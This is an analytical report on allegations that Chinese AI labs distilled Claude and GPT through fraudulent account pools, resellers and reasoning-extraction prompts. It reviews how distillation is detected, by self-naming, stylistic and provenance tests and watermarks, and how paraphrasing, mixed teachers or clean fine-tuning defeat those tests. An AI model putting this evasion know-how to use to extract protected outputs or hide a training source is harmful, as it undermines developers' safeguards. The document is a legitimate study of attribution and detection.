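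The content of a request can also point to the wrong company. A request containing a company's internal documents might come from a contractor, and one containing its code might come from a former employee who kept a copy. Moonshot releases the weights of many Kimi models, so a request that mentions Kimi could come from any business that runs one. Details that nobody outside the company could have known are much better evidence. If Anthropic could prove that a request was sent in May, and it named a model that the company first announced in August, the sender would probably not be an impostor.

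To test the claim that Moonshot and DeepSeek forwarded customers' requests to Claude, an investigator could buy access to Kimi directly from Moonshot, send it a question containing a long random string, and ask Anthropic to search its logs for the string. If it appeared there seconds later in twenty separate trials, coincidence could be ruled out. The investigator should buy directly from Moonshot because many of the forwarded requests came from users of third-party routing services, and a router could itself have sent a request to Claude while telling the customer that Kimi would answer it. This would make little financial sense, since Claude is usually the more expensive model, but it would make more sense for a router with stolen keys. Anthropic did not mention running such a test, and it might no longer work if the forwarding has stopped.

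### Matching timing and other companies' reports

Anthropic also said it had confirmed the timing of MiniMax's campaign against MiniMax's public product roadmap. A match like this is easy to find by luck when several companies release models often. If six companies each release a model every three months, and an investigator counts any release within two weeks after a burst of traffic as a match, each company has about a 15% chance of matching by luck. The chance that at least one matches is about 63%, assuming their schedules are independent.

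Anthropic detected the campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training, so it had the chance to predict the release. If Anthropic recorded at the time which company it suspected and what it expected that company to release, a dated copy of that record would be stronger evidence than the roadmap match alone, because the prediction could have turned out wrong. Anthropic has not published such a record.

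It also said that MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release. I would expect much the same from a reseller serving programmers, since many of them would want the newest model immediately. The switch is good evidence that someone was following Claude releases, but much weaker evidence that it was MiniMax.

Other companies can sometimes confirm an attribution. Anthropic said that industry partners had observed the same actors on their own platforms in some of the February cases. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) cited a Bloomberg report that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had begun working together against Chinese distillation. This cooperation helps the companies find campaigns but makes their findings less independent.

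A second company's findings can add much more if they are independent of the first's. The likelihood ratio of a piece of evidence is how much more probable the evidence is if the allegation is true than if it is false. Suppose an investigator initially puts the chance that a particular laboratory is responsible at 10%, then finds evidence with a likelihood ratio of 20. The probability rises to about 69%. If another company independently finds equally strong evidence, the ratios multiply to 400 and the probability rises to about 98%. But if the other company only found addresses from Anthropic's list in its own logs and adopted Anthropic's conclusion about who was responsible, the probability should stay near 69%, because the match shows only that the accounts were active at both companies, which was already likely.

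The allegations against Moonshot have the same problem. In September, Anthropic and OpenAI described campaigns that accessed protected reasoning by carrying it from one session into another, and both named Moonshot. But Anthropic said that DeepSeek used the same method, and outside researchers found a similar weakness in OpenAI's models. The method alone therefore cannot identify Moonshot, and how much weight the two companies' agreement deserves depends on what other evidence each company has.

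### Transfer stations and shared pools

A transfer station, which resells access to a model through a pool of accounts, makes nearly all of these signals harder to interpret. Its software sends each customer's request through whichever account is free. The accounts share payment methods, servers and timing because the reseller runs them all, so an investigator who groups them correctly has identified the reseller but not its customers. There may be only one customer, a laboratory, or the laboratory's requests may be mixed with those of 3,000 programmers who want help with their code.

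According to Anthropic, Alibaba used two main pools of fraudulent accounts, and requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi also went through some of them. An investigator who attributed all the requests on those accounts to Alibaba would overstate Alibaba's total and might also count some of DeepSeek's exchanges twice.

Suppose a pool of accounts carries 10 million exchanges. Six million contain a fixed instruction that the developer has tied to Alibaba, and the other four million contain nothing that identifies a customer. Counting by request attributes 6 million exchanges to Alibaba, while counting by account attributes all 10 million. The true number is probably in between, because Alibaba could also have sent requests without the instruction.

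Anthropic could have counted either way. It said that Alibaba's system added a fixed prompt to each request to make Claude write out its reasoning, which would make those requests fairly easy to count individually. But it did not say that its total of over 151 million exchanges includes only those requests. If a tenth of the total belonged to other customers, those exchanges would number about 15 million, more than the 12.1 million that Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek over 14 days in July. Alibaba's campaign would still be by far the largest, but the same kind of error could completely change the findings about DeepSeek or Xiaomi.

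How traffic moves after a ban can help distinguish a customer from a reseller. Anthropic said that when it banned the first pool, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to the second. If only the requests with Alibaba's fixed prompt moved, one customer probably had access to both pools. If everything moved at once, including the unrelated programmers' requests, the reseller may have switched suppliers. Anthropic has not said which it saw. The NSA, CISA and FBI advisory says that Chinese companies have systems that switch routes automatically when a developer blocks one, but resellers also have reason to build such systems.

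Counts based on traffic can also be too low, since they miss any transcripts that a laboratory buys, as SenseTime allegedly did. Those exchanges were other people's ordinary use, so they look like ordinary use in the traffic.

Anthropic made the more serious claim that MiniMax owned the reseller. It said that MiniMax had set up a proxy service through a shell company with no obvious links to the laboratory, and that the service offers models from Anthropic and OpenAI but none from Chinese developers. Anthropic took this as a sign that the service exists to harvest exchanges with American models. The choice of models is weak evidence, because people in China can buy Chinese models easily and legally, so a reseller that only wanted to make money would also concentrate on American ones.

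MiniMax's ownership of the shell company is the important part of the claim, and Anthropic did not explain how it established this. Ownership might be easy to check, since company registries, domain records or payment accounts could link the shell company to MiniMax, but nobody else can check because Anthropic did not name the company.

A mistake about who is behind a pool of accounts matters when Anthropic publishes a company's name. It may not matter much in Anthropic's day-to-day work, because fraudulent accounts break its rules whoever uses them, and it can ban them all.

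### What OpenAI and Google disclosed in February

OpenAI's memo of 12 February made two claims of different strength. According to The News' *OpenAI warns US lawmakers over DeepSeek AI threat*, OpenAI wrote that it had "observed accounts associated with DeepSeek employees" developing ways around its access restrictions. OpenAI also wrote that it knew DeepSeek employees had developed code to obtain outputs from American models for distillation.

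The word "associated" could mean that the accounts used confirmed company email addresses, or that the link was guessed from usernames. API customers normally write code to collect outputs, so the claim about code depends on what the code was for. OpenAI might know this if the employees had asked ChatGPT to help write the code, or if OpenAI had seen what they did with the outputs. Taipei Times (2026) reported that the claim about accounts came from an internal OpenAI review, which suggests that no outside investigator linked the accounts to the company.

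The House committee's chair, John Moolenaar, went further in his statement on the memo, saying that Chinese companies had "ripped off OpenAI to build DeepSeek", according to the Taipei Times. A list of accounts is poor evidence for that claim, which is about training and its effect. DeepSeek and its parent, High-Flyer, did not immediately respond to Reuters, according to The News.

OpenAI had been investigating for about a year by then. TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* reports that it opened an investigation with Microsoft shortly after R1's release. Microsoft's involvement could provide some independent evidence if Microsoft had its own logs, rather than only reviewing OpenAI's.

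Google made a much smaller claim in its disclosure on 13 February. According to TechInformed, it described a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts that tried to make Gemini reveal its reasoning traces. Google blamed companies and researchers in general terms, according to The Decoder. Readers have to trust Google about the count and the purpose, but because it named no company, there is no attribution to assess and no accused company to reply. Two months later, in written testimony to the House committee, Mahmood listed Google among the companies that had accused Chinese companies of distillation attacks. Readers of that testimony could easily assume that Google had traced the campaign to a particular Chinese laboratory.

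### What Anthropic disclosed

Anthropic's February statement gave the fullest account of its methods. Anthropic claimed "high confidence" for all three laboratories, but the evidence it described was weaker for MiniMax. For DeepSeek and Moonshot, it cited metadata that led to individual people. For MiniMax, it cited metadata, "infrastructure indicators" (presumably servers or software that the accounts had in common) and the roadmap match, but didn't say that any of these led to a person. Anthropic may have had more evidence on MiniMax than it described, but readers can't tell from the statement why it was equally confident. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of the 16 million exchanges, so the total depends mostly on that attribution.

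Anthropic ended the statement by saying it was publishing "to make the evidence available to everyone with a stake in the outcome". The statement contained counts, descriptions and conclusions, but no account identifiers, addresses or dated samples of traffic.

Anthropic does publish such details in other cases. The September report that covers distillation also describes a fraudulent dating-app business that used Claude to play its fake users. For that case, Anthropic listed web domains, a network address and the names of mobile apps, which another security team could look up and perhaps find mistakes in. The distillation chapter has no such list for any of the seven laboratories. This omission is partly excusable because the addresses in a residential proxy network mostly belong to uninvolved households, but that reason doesn't apply to MiniMax's alleged shell company or to servers that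 the laboratories controlled.

The September report gave new totals for five of the seven companies. Besides Alibaba, it attributed over 23 million exchanges to Moonshot between May and July, over 12.1 million to DeepSeek in 14 days of July, over 3.4 million to Zhipu in 17 days of June and July, and over 400,000 to Xiaomi in 20 days of March and April. Ranking the companies by these totals is misleading because the periods differ so much. DeepSeek averaged about 860,000 exchanges a day and Moonshot about 250,000, although Moonshot's total is nearly twice as large. Anthropic gave no count for SenseTime, and none for MiniMax in this report.

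Outsiders could check at least one part of Anthropic's account of Xiaomi. Anthropic suggested that Xiaomi launched its MiMo-V2-Pro model with a free trial, and then extended the trial, to collect developers' conversations that it could replay through Claude. Anthropic also said that most of the traffic began just as the trial was ending. The trial dates are public, so publishing daily traffic counts would let readers compare them. Even a perfect match wouldn't establish the motive, because companies often extend free trials to attract customers, and Xiaomi could have decided to use the conversations only after it had them.

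### Whether the two Alibaba counts agree

According to Constantin, Anthropic's June letter attributed nearly 29 million exchanges between April and June to operators linked to Alibaba's Qwen laboratory. The September report put the number at over 151 million between May and July. The periods overlap, so the two figures may conflict.

If the June count of 29 million exchanges was complete, at least 122 million of the 151 million in the September total came after the period covered by the letter. Anthropic said that Alibaba's traffic peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day. Even at that rate every day, 122 million exchanges would take about 41 days, so the letter's period would have had to end by about 20 June for them to fit before the end of July.

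The figures are easier to reconcile if the period ended in the first days of June. Alibaba would then have averaged a little over 2 million exchanges a day through the rest of June and July, at least double its average rate in the letter. That is possible, particularly if Alibaba was hurrying to collect data before Anthropic blocked it. Any exchanges from April in the June count would widen the gap, because the September total does not include April.

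The account numbers are harder to reconcile. The June letter counted nearly 25,000 accounts, or about 1,160 exchanges per account. At that rate, 151 million exchanges would have required about 130,000 accounts. The September report describes one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, gives no size for the other, and says that more than 3,500 accounts were in use at the peak. Perhaps the second pool was very large, or perhaps the summer accounts lasted longer and each handled more exchanges, which would fit the peak rate of about 860 exchanges per account per day.

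Both differences could also have arisen because Anthropic went back through its logs after June and attributed old traffic to Alibaba that it had missed, or because it started counting a wider range of requests. Either would be normal in an investigation. Much of the apparent growth from 29 million to 151 million would then come from better detection or broader counting, and people who cite the figures as evidence of a rapidly growing campaign would be wrong. Anthropic could settle this by publishing a chart of daily exchanges and active accounts from April to July and noting any change in how it counted.

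### OpenAI's case against Moonshot

OpenAI disclosed more about the timing of the July campaign than about who was behind it. Johnson reported that OpenAI first saw low-level activity on 1 July. The 16,000 requests from 4,000 users all came on 24 and 25 July. The number of suspicious users had reached 15,000 by 28 July, when OpenAI said it had fully disrupted the operation.

OpenAI attributed only a "core cluster" of this activity to individuals working on Moonshot's behalf, and said it was unclear whether all the activity was related. It did not give the cluster's size, so Moonshot's share of the 16,000 requests is unknown. The rapid growth in users might mean that Moonshot was expanding its campaign, but it could also mean that a reseller had adopted the technique, or that several groups had learned it from one another.

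OpenAI called the activity "consistent with adversarial distillation", which leaves room for other purposes. A press report, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026), was less careful and summarised the allegation as wide-scale distillation by Moonshot to improve its own models.

OpenAI's statement has a section on attribution, but Johnson found no technical evidence or reasoning in it. When his outlet, CyberScoop, asked for more, OpenAI declined "for security reasons". So although Anthropic's February statement had gaps, it gave readers more to assess than OpenAI's did seven months later.

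### What readers can check, and how the accused replied

The table lists what an outsider can test in each case without access to private logs. Where an entry is "None found", the company may still have replied somewhere that attracted little coverage.

| Allegation | What a reader can check | What a reader must take on trust | Reply from the accused |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI on DeepSeek, February | The wording of the memo | The link between accounts and employees, and the purpose of the code | No immediate response to Reuters |
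| Google, February | Very little | The count and the purpose | No named company to reply |
| Anthropic on DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, February | MiniMax's roadmap and release dates | All counts, the metadata matches and the dates of the traffic | None found |
| Anthropic on Alibaba, June and September | Whether the published totals fit together | The counts, and how much of each pool's traffic was Alibaba's | No response to the Global Times by 25 June |
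| Anthropic on Moonshot and DeepSeek, September | Whether their services forward requests now, with Anthropic's help | Past forwarding, and what the companies saved | None found |
| Anthropic on Zhipu, September | When GLM 5.3 came out | The counts, and the employees' reasons for switching models | None found |
| Anthropic on Xiaomi, September | The dates of the free trial | When the traffic began, and Xiaomi's motive | None found |
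| Anthropic on SenseTime and MiniMax, September | Almost nothing while the data vendors and the shell company remain unnamed | The purchases, and who owns the shell company | None found |
| OpenAI on Moonshot, September | That similar weaknesses existed, from outside researchers | The link to Moonshot and the size of the core cluster | None found |

The fullest replies have come from people who do not speak for the accused companies. Chen and Zhang, writing in the Global Times, quoted Tian Feng, the former dean of a research institute at SenseTime. He said that Chinese companies had advanced through lawful data and better algorithms, and that Anthropic had accused Alibaba because it was anxious about losing its technological lead. Less than three months later, Anthropic accused SenseTime too. The Chinese government issued its denials in response to Washington rather than the developers. The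 foreign ministry was replying to the White House in April. The Ministry of Commerce issued its denial, reported in eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*, a day before Anthropic published its September report.

None of the companies discussed particular accounts in these replies. They cannot easily dispute a list they have not seen, and an innocent company might only be able to offer a denial. But Alibaba could say whether its Qwen staff used Claude through resellers between April and July, and if so, what for, without seeing Anthropic's list.

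## Looking for a teacher's traces in the accused model

Anyone who can use an accused company's model can test it, without seeing the accuser's account logs or the company's training data. If the model learned from Claude's outputs, its own outputs may resemble Claude's in ways that an unrelated model's would not. Such a test can provide evidence about how the model was trained, but it can't show who collected the outputs or whether they broke any rules.

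Each test begins with a null hypothesis, a statement that should be true of a model that wasn't distilled, such as "this model agrees with Claude no more often than unrelated models do". The investigator then computes a test statistic, a number that should be higher for a distilled model, and a p-value, the probability that a model fitting the null hypothesis would score at least that high. Someone who accuses every model with a p-value under 5% should wrongly accuse about 5% of innocent models, but only if innocent models fit the null hypothesis. Many may not, because they train on text from the public web, and Claude and ChatGPT wrote a lot of that text.

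Some tests need only a model's outputs, which any customer can collect. Others also need the probability the model gives each token. Commercial services often withhold these probabilities, but anyone can compute them from released weights. Several of the accused companies release the weights of some of their models, so outsiders can examine those models more closely than they can examine Claude.

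### Models that give the wrong name

The simplest evidence is a conversation in which an accused company's model calls itself Claude or ChatGPT. A model trained on Claude's outputs might learn to produce sentences such as "I'm Claude, made by Anthropic." Any user can measure the test statistic, which is the share of conversations in which the model gives that name. The implied null hypothesis is that this share is no higher than it is for models without such training.

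Models also misidentify themselves for reasons other than distillation. Li, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus*, found such errors in 7 of 27 models. They also cited earlier examples, including one in which Google's Gemini-Pro, answering a question in Chinese, identified itself as Wenxin, a model from the Chinese company Baidu. Few people would conclude from this that Google had distilled Gemini from Wenxin. When Spark, a model from the Chinese company iFlytek, appeared to name OpenAI as its developer, iFlytek blamed widely used training data that contained OpenAI links.

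Li and colleagues attributed the confusion to hallucination because the confused models' outputs differed statistically from those of the models they named. That comparison can rule out a copy sold under a new name but not distillation, since a distilled student's outputs also differ from its teacher's.

*Just Ask* (2026) found a similar rate a little over a year later, with 11 of 41 models naming the wrong developer. Four models named Anthropic but were developed by the Allen Institute for AI, ByteDance, Mistral and Prime Intellect. None of those developers is among the seven laboratories in Anthropic's September report.

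A developer can also correct the name a model gives itself without changing how it trains the rest of the model. *STEMMA* (Krishna and Jain, 2026) hid questions about identity inside stories, puzzles and pictures, and asked evasive models up to three follow-up questions. Across 16 models, the share of conversations in which a model directly gave a wrong identity ranged from 0% to 82%, the figure for MiniMax-M2.5. The share fell from 61% to 11% between Kimi K2.5 and K2.6, and from 74% to 14% between Qwen3.5-Plus and Qwen3.6-Plus. Anthropic named both Qwen 3.5 and Qwen 3.6 as products of Alibaba's distillation campaign. If Anthropic is right, Alibaba fixed most of the naming problem while still distilling Claude.

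None of these studies measured how often a model calls itself Claude when its training contained none of Claude's outputs, so the test's false-positive rate is unknown. A model calling itself Claude is therefore little more than a reason to investigate further. If it gives its correct name, that is even weaker evidence of innocence, because a developer can use a simple text search to delete every response that mentions Claude from the training data.

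### Style and repeated mistakes

Habits of style are harder to delete than a name, but also harder to measure. In *Who Taught You That?*, Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues (2025) trained copies of GPT-2, a small old model, on the outputs of five larger ones, then tried to identify each student's teacher from the student's text. Neither counting shared words nor picking the teacher that gave the text the highest probability did much better than guessing.

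Grammatical patterns worked better. The phrases "the likely cause of" and "a common form of" share no content words, but both consist of an article, an adjective, a noun and a preposition. The researchers trained a simple classifier on the teachers' most frequent four-word grammatical patterns. It identified the right teacher 51% to 71% of the time, depending on the dataset, compared with 20% for guessing. The null hypothesis was therefore only that the classifier was guessing. The classifier needed only outputs, but it always picked one of the five teachers, so it would have done so even for a model that hadn't been distilled from any of them. That makes it useful for choosing between possible teachers when an investigator already knows that the model was distilled.

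Shared mistakes can be stronger evidence of distillation than shared style. Two models may both answer 408 when asked for 17 × 24 simply because that is correct, but if both answer 418 and share hundreds of other wrong answers, their agreement needs another explanation. It could still come from a faulty answer key that both developers found online. The better null hypothesis is therefore that the accused model's mistakes match Claude's no more often than they match those of other models with access to the same web pages.

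Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, found a much narrower habit. OpenAI's o1 and o3 models used unusual characters, outside the basic English keyboard set, more often than other models did. The researchers replaced those characters in o1's text with plain codes, measured how much a student's probability for the text dropped, and compared that with the drop for an earlier model. The gap between the two drops was 0.057 to 0.073 in four students that they had distilled from o1, and at most 0.037 in nine control models that were not expected to have learned from o1. The size of the gap therefore separated the two groups, but a test of statistical significance would not have, because the gap was also significant in three of the controls.

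DeepSeek-R1 had a gap of 0.94, about 13 times the largest gap among the known students. This might mean o1's text strongly influenced R1, which would support OpenAI's January 2025 allegation. The gap might also come from the comparison model, an older and much smaller DeepSeek model that may have been a poor match. Rawat and colleagues used only 100 questions for this measurement and treat it as a cue, not as standalone evidence.

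### Statistical provenance tests

More formal tests compare the suspected pair of models with pairs that have no connection. In *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025) gave models random prompts whose next token was hard to predict, then measured the share of prompts on which two models produced the same token. The test needs only the models' outputs. Its null hypothesis is that the accused model agrees with its suspected parent no more often than with a control model. The investigator has to reject this separately for every control, with a stricter threshold to allow for the number of comparisons.

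Across more than 600 models, it found 80% to 90% of the derived ones, with a precision of 90% to 95%. Precision, the share of positive results that are correct, is easy to mistake for a false-positive rate. If a test finds 85 of 100 derived models with a precision of 92%, it must also have flagged about 7 unrelated models. The false-positive rate is then 7% if the benchmark contained 100 unrelated models, or 0.7% if it contained 1,000.

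The test was also designed to detect models made by fine-tuning another model's weights, as Cognition did openly when it built SWE-2 from Kimi K3. A student that started from its own weights and trained on Claude's text may agree with Claude much less often. Nikolić and colleagues also warn that two independently developed models can look related because they share a purpose, as two medical models might, and that badly chosen controls make this problem worse.

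*Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) gives a better form of answer, a set of models that should contain every true relative of the suspect with a stated probability. Its method repeatedly looks for a model that is unusually similar to the suspect, adds it to the set and tests the rest, until no remaining model stands out. This method also looks for base models rather than teachers, but a set would suit distillation too. The evidence there might support only "Claude, R1 or a model trained on either".

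*Knowledge Distillation Detection for Open-weights Models* (Shi, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) presents a test for distillation that uses the student's weights and ordinary access to the teacher. The test creates artificial inputs and computes a score from the models' responses. It improved detection accuracy over the best alternative by 59.6% on one set of images and 71.2% on another. But the models in those experiments classified or generated images, and the test may not work as well on text.

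#### Comparing a model with its earlier version

The main test by Rawat and colleagues compares the accused model with an earlier version of itself. For each candidate teacher, it measures how much more probable the teacher's text is under the new version than under the old one. Suppose the average log-probability per token rose from −1.5 to −1.1 for Claude's answers and from −1.4 to −1.2 for Gemini's. Claude's score is 0.4 and Gemini's is 0.2, so Claude leads by 0.2. The null hypothesis is that the leader's margin is no larger than a threshold set on models with known teachers. The researchers accuse a teacher only if its margin exceeds the threshold on two separate sets of questions. The test requires token probabilities from both versions.

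The comparison ranked the true teacher first among the candidates for all 19 students that the researchers had trained, and for seven public models known to come from DeepSeek-R1. Deciding whether to make an accusation at all was harder, and the test named the true teacher for only 13 of the 19 students. When the researchers removed the true teacher from the candidates, the test never named a wrong one, provided that they had set the threshold using other students of the same teacher. When they set it without that teacher's students, the test named a wrong teacher in 5 of 19 cases.

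Even a result of 0 out of 19 is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 15%. All of these models had a real teacher, so the errors were in which teacher was identified. The experiment did not measure how often the test would produce a false match for a model that had no teacher.

The test depends heavily on reasoning traces. When the researchers used only R1's final answers, identification of R1's students fell from 100% to zero. Anthropic and OpenAI hide most of their models' reasoning from customers, so an outside investigator would have trouble running this test for Claude or GPT. As the accuser, Anthropic could run it with Claude's full traces, but nobody else could reproduce the evidence.

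It also can't measure how much distillation took place. It ranked a student's true teacher first even when the student had trained on only 32 examples. A model that picked up a few dozen Claude transcripts late in its training might therefore look much like one trained on millions.

Rawat and colleagues applied the test to three models whose teachers, if any, are unknown. For Alibaba's QwQ-32B, the top-ranked candidate teacher by a wide margin was DeepSeek-R1, which came out between QwQ's preview and its final release. For R1 itself, o1 and the QwQ preview ranked near the top. For OpenAI's open model, GPT-OSS-120B, the leading candidates were R1 and the QwQ preview. Anyone who cites the R1 result as evidence that DeepSeek copied OpenAI would also have to count the GPT-OSS result as evidence that OpenAI copied DeepSeek, unless they can give a reason to treat the two differently.

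The researchers suggest that all three models may share an ancestry that includes o1. They also had no suitable earlier version of GPT-OSS and had to use GPT-2 XL, which is many years older, so that result deserves the least confidence. They call all three findings preliminary. (One of them works at OpenAI, which also helped to fund the study.)

#### Training models to imitate both stories

Chen and Du (2026), in *Poster*, took a more direct approach to the false-positive rate. They trained 50 small models on a teacher's reasoning and another 50 on reference answers to the same kind of questions, without using the teacher. These "shadow" models serve as examples of guilty and innocent models, and the null hypothesis is that the accused model behaves like the innocent group. For each of 500 questions, they calculated how much better the guilty group explained the accused model's predictions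 than the innocent group did, then added up the results. Two versions of the test need token probabilities, while a third only checks how often the accused model's most likely next token matches the teacher's.

A single question detected fewer than 10% of distilled models at a 5% false-positive rate. All 500 questions together separated the distilled models from the innocent ones perfectly, with an estimated false-positive rate of about 2%, the lowest that could be established with 50 innocent models.

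The perfect score comes from favourable conditions. The accused models started from the same base model as the shadow models and followed the same training procedure, and their questions came from the set used for the test. An investigator would struggle to reproduce any of these conditions for a frontier model, where training even one realistic shadow model might cost millions of dollars. The innocent group is also unrealistic, since its fine-tuning data contained no AI-written reasoning from any source.

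The method suggests a test that an accuser is well placed to run. Chen and Du assume that the questions come from the accuser's logs of the suspected traffic. Anthropic could take the questions it attributes to Moonshot, along with similar questions that never passed through those accounts, and measure how well a Kimi model predicts Claude's answers to each set. A general resemblance to Claude would raise both scores. A much higher score on the logged questions would suggest that Moonshot had trained on those exchanges, whoever ran the accounts. That result would connect the traffic to the model, which neither account records nor an ordinary similarity test can do.

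### Watermarks that survive training

The tests so far depend on habits that a teacher happens to have, whereas a watermark is a pattern that the teacher's developer adds on purpose. Often several next words would do equally well, and a model normally picks among them at random. With a watermark, a secret key and the preceding few words determine the choice. Readers don't notice the pattern, but someone with the key can check whether a text contains more of the words the key favours than chance would explain.

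The older black-box test applies the same check to the student. Its null hypothesis is that the student produces the choices promoted by the watermark key no more often than chance. *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024) reported that fine-tuning a student on watermarked text leaves a detectable trace, but that training on text without a watermark is difficult to detect in the most realistic conditions.

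*Watermark Basins* (Chang, Elsahar and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, introduces a more sensitive test that also needs only the student's outputs. The test feeds those outputs to a separate small model and computes how that model's weights would have to change to make the text more probable. It does the same with text that the teacher wrote under the true key, and under 999 decoy keys that nobody used to make the student's training data. It then removes the changes that ordinary models' text has in common, since any worked mathematics pushes the weights in similar directions. The remaining changes show how closely the student's text matches each key.

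The null hypothesis is that the student's text contains no information about the true key. In that case the true key is equally likely to finish anywhere in the ranking of 1,000, and the p-value is

p = (1 + number of decoys that match at least as well) / 1,000

If the true key ranks first, the p-value is 0.001. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the test detected 79% of 1,200 distilled students when the watermark depended on one preceding token, and 45% when it depended on three. The older test detected 29% and 1.3% in the same two cases. Anthropic's watermark uses "a few words that come before", so the three-token figures are probably the better guide to Claude.

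Detection varied widely depending on what the student had learned and what happened to it afterwards. The table gives results for students that learned from mathematical reasoning, using watermarks that depend on three tokens and a nominal false-positive rate of 1%.

| Conditions | Distilled students detected |
|---|---|
| All the teacher's text watermarked, similar questions in the test | 99% |
| Teacher's outputs sampled with about half the usual randomness setting | 51% |
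| At most 10% of the teacher's text watermarked | About 1%, no better than chance |
| Further reinforcement learning on clean tasks | 93% to 100% |
| Further fine-tuning on clean multilingual mathematics | 4% |
| Further fine-tuning on clean code and science reasoning | 1% |
| Programming questions in the test | 4% |
| Ordinary chat questions in the test | 1% |

Fewer than 2,000 clean examples were enough to hide the watermark, so a developer could hide it by accident during ordinary training. The pattern was still in the weights, and a test with access to them detected about 95% of the students that had trained on code and science, at the same 1% threshold. The test also needed the watermarked text that the students had learned from. Most investigators wouldn't have that text, but an accuser with good logs might, and Moonshot and DeepSeek have both released model weights.

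The false-positive rates are averages over many possible keys, but a developer will probably use one key for a long time. At a nominal rate of 5%, the typical key flagged 4.3% of results from clean models, while the worst flagged between 23% and 26%. Chance alone would give some keys high rates in a sample this size, but probably none above about 14%. A developer should therefore test its key on models that can't have learned from it before using the key to accuse anyone.

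Claude's watermark is too new to settle most of the existing allegations. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026), dated 14 August, announced it for future models, and Anthropic says that it is adding watermarks to older ones. The campaigns in its September report ran no later than July. Unless Anthropic had an earlier watermark that it has not disclosed, the outputs harvested in those campaigns contain no pattern to find. (The US Treasury Secretary has also made a claim about watermarks, which the next section examines.)

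Even for later campaigns, the watermark is limited evidence. Anthropic says it is sparser in code and factual passages, where fewer words are interchangeable, and that code is one of the abilities distillers want most. The watermark also carries no information about the customer, so finding it in a student model would not identify the account that the text came from.

Some researchers are designing patterns to survive distillation. Xu and Robey (2026), in *Antidistillation Fingerprinting*, use a stand-in for the student to choose the tokens that should be easiest to detect after training. They report that these fingerprints are easier to detect than earlier ones, with little loss of quality, even when they do not know the student's architecture.

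### Rewritten text and several teachers

A company might rewrite a teacher's text before training on it. Chen and Du tried their test on students trained on paraphrased reasoning. The evidence was weaker when the teacher paraphrased itself, and weaker still when a different model did the rewriting. The test still flagged every student at the 5% level, but their scores moved into the gap between the guilty and innocent groups. Retraining the guilty shadow models on paraphrased text restored the separation, but this helps only if the investigator guesses what kind of rewriting took place.

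Rawat and colleagues leave open what their test would find if one model wrote the text and another rewrote it. The test might point to the first model, the second, a mixture of the two or neither. If a company had Qwen rewrite Claude's answers, the test could indicate with high confidence that the student had learned from Qwen, which would be no use in showing that the answers originally came from Claude.

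A company may have good reasons to rewrite training text. *TraceForge* (2026) describes a method in which a model from the student's own family writes the reasoning in a style familiar to the student. The paper reports that this text trained the student much better than the reasoning and answers of Qwen-Max, the strongest model that its authors' rules allowed them to distil. It presents one variant, in which all the training text comes from the student's own family, as a way to respect other developers' terms. An output test on such a student should show only the family's own style. The result would be the same if a company had used a rival's answers to decide which of its own model's texts to keep.

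Ordinary quality filtering weakens the tests less. After removing wrong and repetitive texts, Chang and colleagues trained their student models on only 1,900 of the 5,000 texts collected from the teacher, and the watermark was still detectable.

Training on several teachers' outputs is a bigger problem. If 10% of a student's fine-tuning data comes from Claude and the rest from models made by the student's developer, the watermark test does no better than guessing, even though the student could have learned its hardest skills from that 10%. Rawat and colleagues assume a single teacher in the last stage of training, but say real models may have several teachers over many stages.

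Most of this research also assumes that the student imitates the teacher's text. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026), for example, concentrates on supervised fine-tuning because it is widely used. But a student that learned only from Claude's grades might show no trace of Claude's style. A negative result therefore can't rule out all the conduct that Anthropic alleges.

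### Teacher text on the public web

Most tests can't rule out that a developer picked up a rival's outputs in an ordinary web crawl. *SynthSentry* (2026), which tries to detect such text in training data, assumes the contamination is incidental and involves no wrongdoer. The developer sees only the text and has no record of which model wrote it.

The accused model may also have learned from Claude's text in a public dataset, or from a licensed teacher model that had learned from Claude. In either case, an accusation of deliberate collection would be wrong, even if a test correctly found Claude's influence.

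Whether a result counts as a false positive depends on the accusation. A test might flag only 5% of models trained on no text from Claude, but a far larger share of models that picked some up from the web. The second group is the relevant one for an accusation of deliberate collection, and it probably includes nearly every recent model.

Suppose an investigator thinks, before any test, that there is a 10% chance a company deliberately distilled Claude. The test detects 80% of models made that way and wrongly flags 5% of other models. Among 1,000 such companies, 100 would be guilty, and the test would flag 80 of them. It would also flag 45 of the 900 innocent companies. A positive result would therefore be correct in 80 of 125 cases, or 64%.

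Now suppose Claude's text on the web makes 40% of innocent models test positive. The test still catches 80 guilty companies, but it also flags 360 innocent ones. A positive result is correct in 80 cases out of 440, or 18%. The likelihood ratio has fallen from 16 to 2, even though the test detects distillation as often as before.

A positive result makes a stronger case when other evidence already points to the company. If account records have raised the probability to 69%, as the single strong piece of evidence did in the earlier example, a positive result raises it to about 97% with the 5% rate and to 82% with the 40% rate.

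The strength of a negative result as evidence of innocence depends mainly on the detection rate. With the original figures, a negative result lowers the probability of guilt from 10% to about 2%. If rewriting has cut the detection rate from 80% to 10%, the probability falls only to 9.5%, and the result gives the company's defence almost no support.

Web contamination may affect watermark tests less. The test by Chang and colleagues failed to detect student models when no more than a tenth of their fine-tuning text carried the watermark, so Claude articles scattered through a huge web crawl should rarely trigger it. A published collection of Claude transcripts could trigger it if a developer used the collection for much of the fine-tuning.

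### How an accuser can manufacture a match

Most of these studies assume an honest investigator. In *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution*, Liu and Zhang (2023) examined how a dishonest one could misuse tests meant to show that one model derives from another. In many such tests, the accuser supplies the inputs on which the two models should agree. An accuser can alter those inputs so that many separately trained models make the same strange mistake. The accused model then makes it too, and the accuser presents this as evidence of copying. The attack always succeeded against the general type of test they studied, and it worked against Amazon's commercial image-recognition service, Rekognition.

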